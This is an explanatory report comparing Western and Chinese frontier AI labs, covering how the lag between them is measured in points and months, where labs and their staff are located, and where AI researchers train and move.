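# Where Frontier AI Research Is Done, and How Close Chinese Labs Are to Western Ones

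## The labs, the models and what "months behind" means

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, train them. The leading labs outside China have American owners and do much of their research in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, so "Western" here means American and British. Their main challengers work in Beijing, Hangzhou and other Chinese cities. Since early 2025, investors, governments and the labs themselves have argued about how far apart the two groups are, usually expressing the gap in months. Estimates in 2026 ranged from about four to twelve months. They differ partly because people disagree about the models and partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

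### The companies

Five Western companies matter most. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, makes Gemini. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known for Llama, a family of models that it let anyone download. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, judges that the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest Western models on sale in December 2026 support this view. They are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

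The Chinese field is more crowded, and its companies have more unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund that trades by mathematical model. Moonshot AI, a start-up whose founder took the name from a Pink Floyd album, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, came out of Tsinghua University. News reports also call it Zhipu, because Z.ai is only its international brand (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). MiniMax, another start-up, works on video and sound as well as text. Three internet giants with money from other businesses also build models. Alibaba, an online shopping company, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes Seedance, a video generator that ranks among the best of its kind. Tencent, a messaging and games company, makes the Hy models. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies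 with competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

Of the Chinese labs, Moonshot has the best claim to being at the frontier. When its Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that one independent index ranked it behind only one US model, and that no open-weight model had ever come so close to the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Moonshot is therefore a little short of first place, but it is at the frontier if being near the top is enough.

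Gul doubts that one Chinese company will ever beat the top American labs on every measure, and expects different companies to lead in different things, as ByteDance has in video. So "China" in "China is six months behind" means whichever Chinese model did best on the test used, rather than a particular lab. During 2026 alone, public attention moved from DeepSeek to Z.ai to Moonshot.

### Weights, benchmarks, compute and distillation

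A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that are set during training and encode what the model has learned. A model has hundreds of billions of them or more. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, points out in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI usually means only open weights, which users can run on their own machines and train further for their own tasks.

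The developer of a closed model keeps the model itself and lets outsiders use it only through its own service or chosen partners, which gives it fine control over who can use what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research have to apply.

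Most leading US models are closed and most leading Chinese ones are open-weight, but there are exceptions. Google and Meta have also published weights, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before it published the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November. The gap between open and closed models is therefore not exactly the gap between China and the United States, although estimates of the two are similar as long as the best open models are Chinese.

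A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For example, a benchmark might consist of programming tasks that count as done only if the code passes an automatic check. Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one index. Others show people two models' answers and rank the models by votes.

Compute is the computing power a company uses to train a model or run it for customers. It comes from specialised chips, most famously Nvidia's, and the US government has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. Companies also use compute after the first long training run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reinforce what works. A new release is therefore not always a new model trained from scratch.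 A model's size is also an unreliable guide to the compute it needs. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, a design called a mixture of experts.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs everywhere do some of it, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models on a vast scale, and Beijing calls the accusations baseless. Distillation complicates the idea of a race, because a lab that relies on another's outputs can start only once it has access to the other's model. It may follow very closely but have no way to overtake.

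### The releases that changed opinion

Opinion about the gap has changed suddenly, usually in the week after a Chinese lab releases a model. The dates below for DeepSeek's models come from the release list in its developer documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and investors took about $1 trillion off the value of US technology shares.
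- November 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which joined that kind of reasoning to long sequences of web searches and other tool use.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek published a preview of V4, and the US government's AI testing centre made its own estimate of how far the model lagged.
- June 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which set the level that Chinese labs then had to reach.
- June 2026: Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a few days after US officials had briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's best models.
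- 16 July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as Gordon (2026) recounts in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot published K3's weights, which made it the largest open-weight model to date according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).
- August 2026: DeepSeek took V4-Pro out of preview and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, both in the middle of the month.
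- 3 September 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that it probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence, a claim that Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*.
- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, and began retiring the month-old V4-Pro in its favour.
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro.
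- 9 November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- 17 November 2026: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday use, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

### Points and months

A score gap is the difference between the best US score and the best Chinese score on one date. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put this gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%.

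The lag is the time between a US model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching the same level. The four-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from a report by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The US testing centre's figure for DeepSeek V4 was about eight months. Before the summer, American lab leaders and officials commonly used a figure of six to twelve months, according to Axios' July article *China just erased America's AI lead*.

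To turn 6% into months, you have to know how fast the scores are rising. Suppose a test has no maximum score, and the best US score rises by 2 points a month until 1 January of year one. From that day, the rate doubles to 4 points a month in both countries.

| Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Score gap | Recent US progress | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, year one | 100 | 88 | 12 points | 2 points a month | 6 months |
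| 1 January, year two | 148 | 136 | 12 points | 4 points a month | 3 months |

On the first date, the Chinese labs score 88, which the US labs passed six months earlier. A year later, the Chinese labs score 136, which the US labs passed on 1 October, three months earlier. The lag has halved, but the Chinese labs have not narrowed the score gap. When progress is steady, the lag equals the score gap divided by the number of points the US labs gain each month, so it can shrink either because the gap narrows or because the US labs improve faster.

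Conversely, when progress is speeding up, a constant lag in months means a widening gap in what the models can do. If the lag had stayed at six months through year two, the score gap would have grown to 24 points.

When scores rise, a constant gap in points shrinks as a percentage. Twelve points is 12% of 100 but about 8% of 148. Most real tests also have a maximum score, and a leader close to it has little room to pull away. The falling percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence may well reflect real catching up, but they cannot establish it on their own.

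Whether the score gap or the lag is more useful depends on who is asking. A company choosing a model cares about the score gap and the price. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, thinks that for 98% of customers a difference of 1% or 2% does not justify paying ten to twenty times more. A government that has seen a worrying ability in a closed American model needs the lag to estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

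### Looking back and looking forward

"Months behind" can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is the age of the US model that the best Chinese model equals, which people can work out today from the scores of released models. The forward-looking gap is how long a Chinese lab will take to equal today's best US model, and any figure for it is a forecast.

The two answers can differ on the same day for the same pair of models. On 1 January of year one in the invented example, the Chinese labs have just reached a score that US labs reached six months earlier, so looking back, the answer is six months. The best US score that day is 100. The Chinese labs then gain 4 points a month and reach 100 on 1 April, so looking forward, the answer is three months. If Chinese progress slowed instead, perhaps because of a chip shortage, the forward answer would be the longer one.

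The summer of 2026 shows how easily people confuse the two. Gordon reports that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. These were forecasts, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 arrived sooner than they predicted. The government's eight-month figure was an estimate of how far DeepSeek's model already lagged in April. Axios took K3 as a sign that this cushion may have collapsed, but the figure could be right for DeepSeek's model in April and still be a poor guide to Moonshot's in July.

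The answer also depends heavily on what "equal" means. Moonshot promised performance close to that of Fable 5, which was then about a month old. Because close is not equal, the backward-looking answer depends on which older US model Moonshot's model does equal, and on which test.

The answer also depends on when the question is asked, because labs release models in steps. If a Chinese model released in July equals a US model from March, the backward-looking gap is four months on launch day. If no better Chinese model has come out by October, the gap has grown to seven months, and it will shrink again with the next Chinese launch. Estimates made just before and just after a big release can therefore differ widely, even if the analysts would have roughly agreed on the same day.

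Chinese labs that match today's best US model will still be behind if US labs have improved in the meantime. In the invented example, the Chinese labs reach 100 on 1 April of year one, when the US labs are at 112.

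## Where frontier labs and their staff are

The frontier labs' office addresses are easy to find, but it is much harder to find out how many researchers work at each one. The labs seldom publish staff numbers by city and rarely separate researchers from salespeople and lawyers. Most of what outsiders know comes from announcements of new offices, company accounts and the property trade, which tracks leases closely. These sources are good evidence of where the companies are, but they show only roughly where the research is done.

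### San Francisco and Silicon Valley

OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, at the northern tip of a peninsula. The older companies grew up to the south in Silicon Valley, a run of smaller towns and office parks from roughly Menlo Park to San Jose. Google's head office is in Mountain View and Meta's is in Menlo Park. xAI built its research team nearby in Palo Alto. The Bay Area includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, as well as Oakland and Berkeley across the water.

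A lab's official address may not show where its staff work. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists its head office as a private mailbox on Market Street, but the company has leased space in five buildings on Howard Street, a few minutes' walk away. The Real Deal (2026), a property news outlet, reported that Anthropic had taken about 250,000 square feet at number 500, 100,000 at number 505 and all of number 300, which it put at 420,000. The property company CBRE reported another 104,000 at number 400 in its *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026) and 72,000 at number 405 in its *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026).

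Counting each building once gives about 950,000 square feet, or 1 million with CBRE's larger figure for number 300. CBRE's second-quarter list also includes a new Anthropic lease of 249,646 square feet at number 500, but this is very probably a new contract for floors that The Real Deal had already included in February, so adding it would count them twice.

OpenAI has a similar amount of space about two miles away in Mission Bay and elsewhere in the city. Its largest recent deal was a sublease of 282,000 square feet in Dropbox's former headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had each leased roughly 1 million square feet in San Francisco over two years. The office vacancy rate in Mission Bay and neighbouring China Basin fell from 41% in early 2024 to 17% by mid-2026, which CBRE attributes mostly to OpenAI and a few other technology tenants.

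Anthropic's new office in Zurich has 2,500 square metres for about 150 workplaces, or about 180 square feet each, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *Presse* (2026), which relays a report in the Swiss newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*. At the same density, the Howard Street buildings would hold around 5,500 people. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (Ward, 2026) reports from the share filing that the company had about 5,300 employees worldwide on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. The estimate for Howard Street could easily be off by a thousand, because offices differ in layout and Anthropic has not yet filled all of the space. Still, Anthropic has leased room for roughly its entire staff in one city while opening offices in several others, which suggests that it expects to keep growing there.

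OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest of many AI companies in San Francisco. CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market* (2026) cites a count by the property company JLL of 413 AI companies occupying 8.5 million square feet in the city. In 2022, JLL counted 23 companies occupying less than 1.1 million. Most of the newcomers sell products that run on other companies' models, make robots, or provide computing services, rather than train frontier models themselves.

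### London

London's role in frontier AI research is mostly due to DeepMind, which started there in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, a research group based mainly in California. Google DeepMind now employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*. That figure covers all its UK staff, and Google does not say how many of them work on Gemini.

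OpenAI opened a London office in mid-2023, its first outside the United States, according to ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'*. In February 2026 the company announced that London would become its largest research centre outside San Francisco. It then had around 30 researchers there, who had worked on GPT-5.2 and on Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The company promised them responsibility for parts of its frontier research, including evaluation and alignment (making models behave as intended). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told City AM in *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* that OpenAI had hired from Google DeepMind before and would offer pay to match.

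Two months later, OpenAI said it had about 200 people in London across research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. If the number of researchers had not changed much since February, they made up about one in seven of that total. The total would therefore greatly overstate OpenAI's research staff in London, although some of the engineers probably do work that another lab would call research.

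OpenAI's UK accounts show an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). This third figure is consistent with the other two, because an average over a year of fast hiring will be well below the number at the end of it. Salaries, share awards and other staff expenses came to £258 million, or about £2.3 million a head. That is not a typical salary, since share awards can greatly increase the figure when a company's value is rising, but it does show why employing a few dozen researchers can be a serious commitment.

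OpenAI's next London office, at King's Cross, will have room for 544 people. OpenAI expects to move in during 2027, although The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* described the office in June as if it were already open. Anthropic has taken space nearby for 800 people, about four times the staff it had in the city at the time, which implies roughly 200. Google DeepMind and Meta are in the same district, the Knowledge Quarter. If OpenAI and Anthropic filled their new offices, they would together have 1,344 people there, well short of Google DeepMind's current UK staff.

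Property figures allow a comparison with San Francisco, though not a very exact one.

| City | Period | Space leased by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| London | 2024 | 130,000 sq ft |
| London | 2025 | 211,000 sq ft |
| London | January to April 2026 | 565,000 sq ft |
| San Francisco | 2025 | 2.5 million sq ft |
| San Francisco | January to March 2026 (CBRE) | about 2.4 million sq ft |
| San Francisco | January to about August 2026 (JLL) | 2.4 million sq ft |

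In 2025 AI companies leased about twelve times as much space in San Francisco as in London. Anthropic's lease of 300 Howard Street alone is about twice what all AI companies leased in London that year. The London figures come from The Next Web. San Francisco's 2025 total comes from CBRE, as reported by GlobeSt (2025), and the first-quarter figure is 58% of the 4.1 million square feet that CBRE recorded for all tenants.

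London has been catching up since, but property companies' figures differ on how fast. By CBRE's count, AI companies leased between five and six times as much space a month in San Francisco as in London in early 2026. By JLL's count, which covers more of the year and comes to the same total, they leased between two and three times as much. CBRE includes renewals, while JLL seems to count only additional space, and each uses its own definition of an AI company. CoStar's *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026) puts AI's share of new leases at 45% in the first quarter and over half in the second. CBRE's first-quarter figure was 58% of all leasing, including renewals.

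London had another 288,000 square feet close to signing in the spring, so its total for the year will be far above any earlier one. However, a few large leases can change a year's total considerably, and a handful of American companies account for much of the growth. A lease is also evidence only that a company plans to hire, and the new staff may be salespeople rather than researchers.

### New York, Seattle and the smaller offices

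Anthropic said in July that it would take a 16-storey building at 330 Hudson Street in Manhattan and double its New York staff to 1,000 within the year, according to *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco, with about 500 people, more than twice as many as London. Anthropic is also growing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Local officials' reactions there ranged from welcome to worries about jobs and hacking, Petersen (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces expansion in Cambridge after ex-employee critsizes AI companies*.

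Seattle matters because Microsoft and Amazon have their head offices in the area and employ large numbers of AI engineers, though neither makes one of the very top models. OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices there to recruit from the same group of engineers. Since 2019, AI companies have leased 9.4 million square feet in Manhattan, Boston and Seattle combined, according to CBRE's *AI Investment Fuels Office Leasing Recovery Across Major Markets* (2026). They leased about 21 million over the same period in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, which CBRE treats as separate markets.

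The frontier labs' offices in continental Europe are smaller, but some do real research. Google has a large engineering office in Zurich, near the technical university ETH, and OpenAI and Anthropic later opened offices in the city. Anthropic's new Zurich office has room for fewer than a fifth as many people as its London one. Meta has had a research laboratory in Paris since 2015. Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, is also based in Paris, but it has not kept up with the American leaders.

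OpenAI's European head office is in Dublin, but the company calls London its research centre. *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles* (Kitson, 2026) reported in July that the Dublin office had just over 100 staff when OpenAI announced 250 more jobs over two years. In October OpenAI added another 200 jobs and an applied AI lab, according to *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI fills all those posts, Dublin will have about 550 people, almost exactly the capacity of the new London office, so headcount alone would rank the two cities equal.

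### Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen

The main Chinese labs have their head offices in four cities. Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance are in Beijing, DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. There is less public data on where their staff work than there is for the American labs, so this section uses head offices as a rough guide. But DeepSeek also has an office in Beijing, and the big internet companies employ engineers in all four cities.

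Beijing has the strongest claim to be China's main AI hub. Its labs cluster in Haidian, the district that contains Tsinghua and Peking universities. ByteDance recently spent the equivalent of $403 million on land there for more offices, according to Site Selection, a magazine about where companies locate. But the Chinese labs are much more spread out than the American ones. The head offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all within about 40 miles of each other, while Beijing and Shenzhen are about 1,200 miles apart. Shanghai and Hangzhou, about an hour apart by fast train, are the closest Chinese equivalent of San Francisco and Silicon Valley.

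Site Selection also sorted a 2026 list of the world's 500 most highly valued AI companies by city, using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. China has 58 of them, including 23 in Beijing, 10 in Shanghai, 6 in Shenzhen and 5 in Hangzhou. Beijing has 40% of the Chinese companies on the list and the Bay Area has at least 42% of the American ones, so by this measure the two countries' AI companies are about equally concentrated in their main centres.

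The list is a poor guide to frontier research because it counts a lab that trains a world-class model the same as a company that sells AI software to dentists. Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, has as many entries as Miami, which has no comparable lab.

### How large is the Bay Area's share?

Several organisations have estimated how much of the AI industry is in the Bay Area. Their estimates range from about a quarter to about four-fifths, mainly because the organisations count different things.

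| Source | What it counts | Bay Area share |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | People working in AI in the US | 27% |
| Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention, generative AI jobs will continue to cluster* | US job adverts for generative AI, year to July 2023 | nearly 25% |
| CSET | AI staff worldwide at six large US technology companies | nearly 50%, including Seattle |
| Site Selection | The world's 500 most highly valued AI companies, 2026 | at least 29% |
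| CBRE's *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) | Venture capital invested in US AI companies since about 2020 | about 80% |

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research centre at Georgetown University. Both of its studies are several years old. Its survey of American cities covers everyone who works in AI, from data scientists at banks to researchers at OpenAI. New York came second with 13% and Seattle third with 9%. This group is far larger than the few thousand people who build the strongest models, so the survey is weak evidence of where those people work.

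The survey also found that San Francisco had the largest AI workforce but the slowest growth, at 18%, while East Coast centres were growing by between 30% and 57%. The difference was a hint that the industry was spreading out. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a rush of companies to San Francisco, and AI companies have now filled much of the space that older technology companies gave up during the pandemic.

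As this rush began, in the year to July 2023, ten metropolitan areas had over 60% of the generative AI jobs advertised in the US, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings predicted that the work would stay in these places because the big technology centres already had the money, computing power and experienced people needed to train large models. Adverts show where companies want to hire, but they are an imperfect count of jobs, because one advert may cover several posts and frontier labs often approach researchers privately without advertising.

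CSET's study of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which dates from before Facebook became Meta in 2021, shows that where AI research appears to be concentrated depends on whether one counts laboratories or staff. CSET found 62 AI laboratories belonging to four of the companies, and 68% were outside the United States. Yet the United States had 68% of the AI staff at all six companies. Both findings can be true because companies open many small laboratories abroad and keep most of their staff at home. London, Zurich and Paris therefore look more important in a count of laboratories than in a count of staff.

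The 2026 list of 500 companies has a different weakness, which is its broad definition of an AI company. It includes Stripe, which handles payments, Canva, which makes design software, and BitMain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency. San Francisco has 70 entries and London has 19. Seven towns further down the peninsula from San Francisco, including Palo Alto, Mountain View and San Jose, have another 73 between them, so a count for "San Francisco" is about half as large if it covers only the city rather than the region.

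The Next Web reports that London has more AI companies with at least 50 employees than San Francisco. This is consistent with the PitchBook list if London has many medium-sized companies but few of the most valuable ones. The count doesn't measure how much frontier research each city does, because Google DeepMind and a 50-person start-up each count as one company.

The Bay Area's share is by far the largest when measured by venture capital. CBRE puts the US total at $578 billion, and a great deal of that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Of all these measures, venture capital probably best reflects where the frontier labs are, because investors put the most money into the companies that train the most expensive models. But it still measures where companies have their head offices, and OpenAI can raise money in San Francisco and spend it on a researcher in London or a data centre in Texas.

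### Is frontier research in two cities?

People in the field often say that frontier AI research happens in San Francisco and London. This is true of the three leading Western labs' head offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London. The description also covers Meta and xAI if "San Francisco" means the whole Bay Area.

The claim that frontier labs are in only two cities does not hold worldwide. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was close enough to the best American models that it is hard to justify leaving Beijing off a list of frontier cities. Hangzhou belongs on it too if DeepSeek or Alibaba counts as a frontier lab. Counting only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keeps the list to two cities, but that definition already excludes every Chinese lab.

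Counting researchers would be the best test, and nobody outside the labs can do it properly. Google DeepMind builds Gemini with teams in both Britain and California, and does not publish the split. OpenAI had about 30 researchers in London in February and does not give a matching number for San Francisco. The available figures suggest that the Bay Area is far ahead, that London is second among Western cities because of Google DeepMind, and that New York may be closer behind than the two-city claim implies. If Anthropic's 1,000 New York staff included even 200 researchers, they would outnumber OpenAI's London group several times over. (Where these people trained, and how often they change employers and countries, is a separate question.)

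The simplest way to locate a lab is by its owner, and by that measure London has none of the leading Western labs, because they all have American owners. The most highly valued British AI company on PitchBook's list is Nscale, which builds data centres and does not train frontier models. Britain hosts a great deal of frontier research but owns no frontier lab. In June, US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's best models. They had the power to do so because Anthropic is based in the US, and the company's office at King's Cross gave the British government no equivalent power. Britain does have priority-access agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but those depend on the companies' cooperation.

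Model releases are harder to assign to a country than they look. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, lists Gemini under both the United States and the United Kingdom. This is a fair description of who makes it, but it causes trouble for anyone adding up the entries. Take the three leading Western families of models, Claude, GPT and Gemini:

| Rule for counting | United States | United Kingdom | Total |
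|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the owner | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Country of the lab's head office | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Full credit to every country listed | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Equal shares for the countries listed | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The third rule counts Gemini twice, so the national totals exceed the number of models. The countries listed also don't always match where the work was done. Researchers in London contributed to GPT-5.2, but people usually call it an American model because OpenAI has its headquarters and most of its staff in the United States. Gemini gets a British label because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and it would presumably keep that label even if half of the company's British researchers moved to California.

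The choice of rule hardly affects a comparison between Chinese and Western labs, because Gemini counts as Western under every rule. It matters more when comparing Britain with the United States, because it determines whether Britain has a frontier lab.

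## Where AI researchers train, work and move

Frontier labs do not say where their researchers studied or worked before, but outsiders can look up the careers of researchers who publish papers. Most studies of AI talent therefore start from papers at a leading conference, usually NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). In the newest studies, more NeurIPS authors work in China than in the United States. It is much less certain that the same is true of the people who build frontier models.

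### Counting conference authors

Analysts take a conference's accepted papers, or a random sample of them, and find out where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and now works. They then count the authors by country. They treat the country of the first degree as the country of origin, because most people start university at home.

The best-known count came from MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) traced the careers of 867 authors of 186 NeurIPS 2022 papers through LinkedIn and personal websites. MacroPolo had done the same for 675 authors from 2019. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for both samples.

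In March 2026, The Economist applied this method to 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers with almost 4,000 authors. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published with the Carnegie Endowment in September, covers many more authors from the same conference. Ma and Yang used the career histories that authors enter on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers. They traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors this way, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

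| Study | Conference year | Authors traced | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 675 | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 867 | 47% | 28% | 42% |
| The Economist | 2025 | almost 4,000 | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| Carnegie Endowment | 2025 | over 10,000 | 57% | 41% | 34% |

Both 2025 studies put China ahead, but neither lead is very secure. MacroPolo's formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a sample of 600 papers, so The Economist's 5-point Chinese lead could be due to chance. Chance matters much less in the Carnegie count, but the authors it counts are not a random sample, because Ma and Yang could not trace about 60% of the people at the conference. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more thoroughly than others do, the count overstates China's share.

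The change over time is too large for this to explain. In 2022 the United States led by 14 points in MacroPolo's figures and by 19 in Carnegie's.

China has gained mainly by keeping its own graduates. The Economist found that about a third of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China in 2019, and 68% did in 2025. Carnegie puts the 2025 share at 69%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Since 57% of all authors have Chinese first degrees, those working in China make up about 39% of the total. All authors working in China make up 41%, so roughly 19 out of 20 of them took their first degree there. This is consistent with IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which reports that special visas and research grants have brought in few foreigners.

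The United States depends far more on immigrants. The Economist found that about 35% of authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, the same share as earned it in the United States.

### Conference authors are not lab staff

The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release open models have less reason to keep their methods secret. Many of the best American researchers work in labs that publish little. If a professor leaves Stanford for Anthropic and stops publishing, the count no longer includes them, and the American share falls even though they are still in the country.

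In 2022, Google employed more of the authors than any other institution. In 2025, the top three employers were Peking University, Tsinghua University and KAIST in South Korea. Google makes some of the world's strongest models and the three universities do not, so a country's position in these rankings is weak evidence of how strong its frontier labs are.

Classifying researchers by first degree can also mislead. Ruochen Wang, who led work on ChatGPT's voice model at OpenAI, spent two years at a university in Shanghai before transferring to the University of Michigan, according to *消息称OpenAI研究员王若宸已离职回国* (杨, 2026). This method would count Wang as American.

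Broader counts disagree on whether China or the United States has more AI researchers. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) covered a report by Digital Science, a company that analyses publication data, which counted 30,000 AI researchers in China. The company's more recent figures are 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, according to 凤凰网. Yet Stanford HAI, which publishes the yearly AI Index, says that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country. Almost half of the Chinese researchers in Digital Science's data are students, compared with about 30% in the West, so part of China's lead comes from people who have not yet started their careers.

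*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses one of the largest datasets, covering 1.6 million technical AI workers, and ranks the United States and India first. It cannot show where China ranks because it leaves out China's domestic workforce. The data come mostly from online professional profiles, which relatively few people in China have. Interface cites other research suggesting that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers.

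### Who built DeepSeek's models

A lab's own technical papers are a better guide to its staff, because they name the people who worked on the models. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, traced the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five major papers. They published the results in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), three months after DeepSeek released R1. The Hoover Institution published their update, which covers two more papers, in June 2026.

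| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors whose careers they could trace | 201 | 271 |
| Entire career at Chinese institutions | 55% | 53.5% |
| Some US experience | 24% | 30% |

The percentages are shares of the authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace. They could not trace the other 85 in the update. Its main result, the wholly Chinese share, would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China and 41% if none had.

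The 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers have more foreign experience than the other authors. Zegart and Johnston classify only ten of them as having only Chinese experience. The 80 authors with some US experience are also the most cited. But in the 2025 study, 63% of those who had been in the United States had spent just one year there.

The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree. This is consistent with the Hoover figures, because a researcher can spend a year at an American university without earning a degree, and the core team for one paper differs from the group that worked on all seven. The studies show that a Chinese lab can build a very strong model mostly with people who trained at home, but not that it could have done so without the minority who had worked abroad.

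Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States trains researchers and then loses them, since 70% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Their data are poor evidence for this because they started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so they were bound to find many who had returned to China and few who had stayed in America.

### Who stays in the United States and who returns

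A better way to measure how many researchers leave the United States is to track people who were already there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 MacroPolo sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

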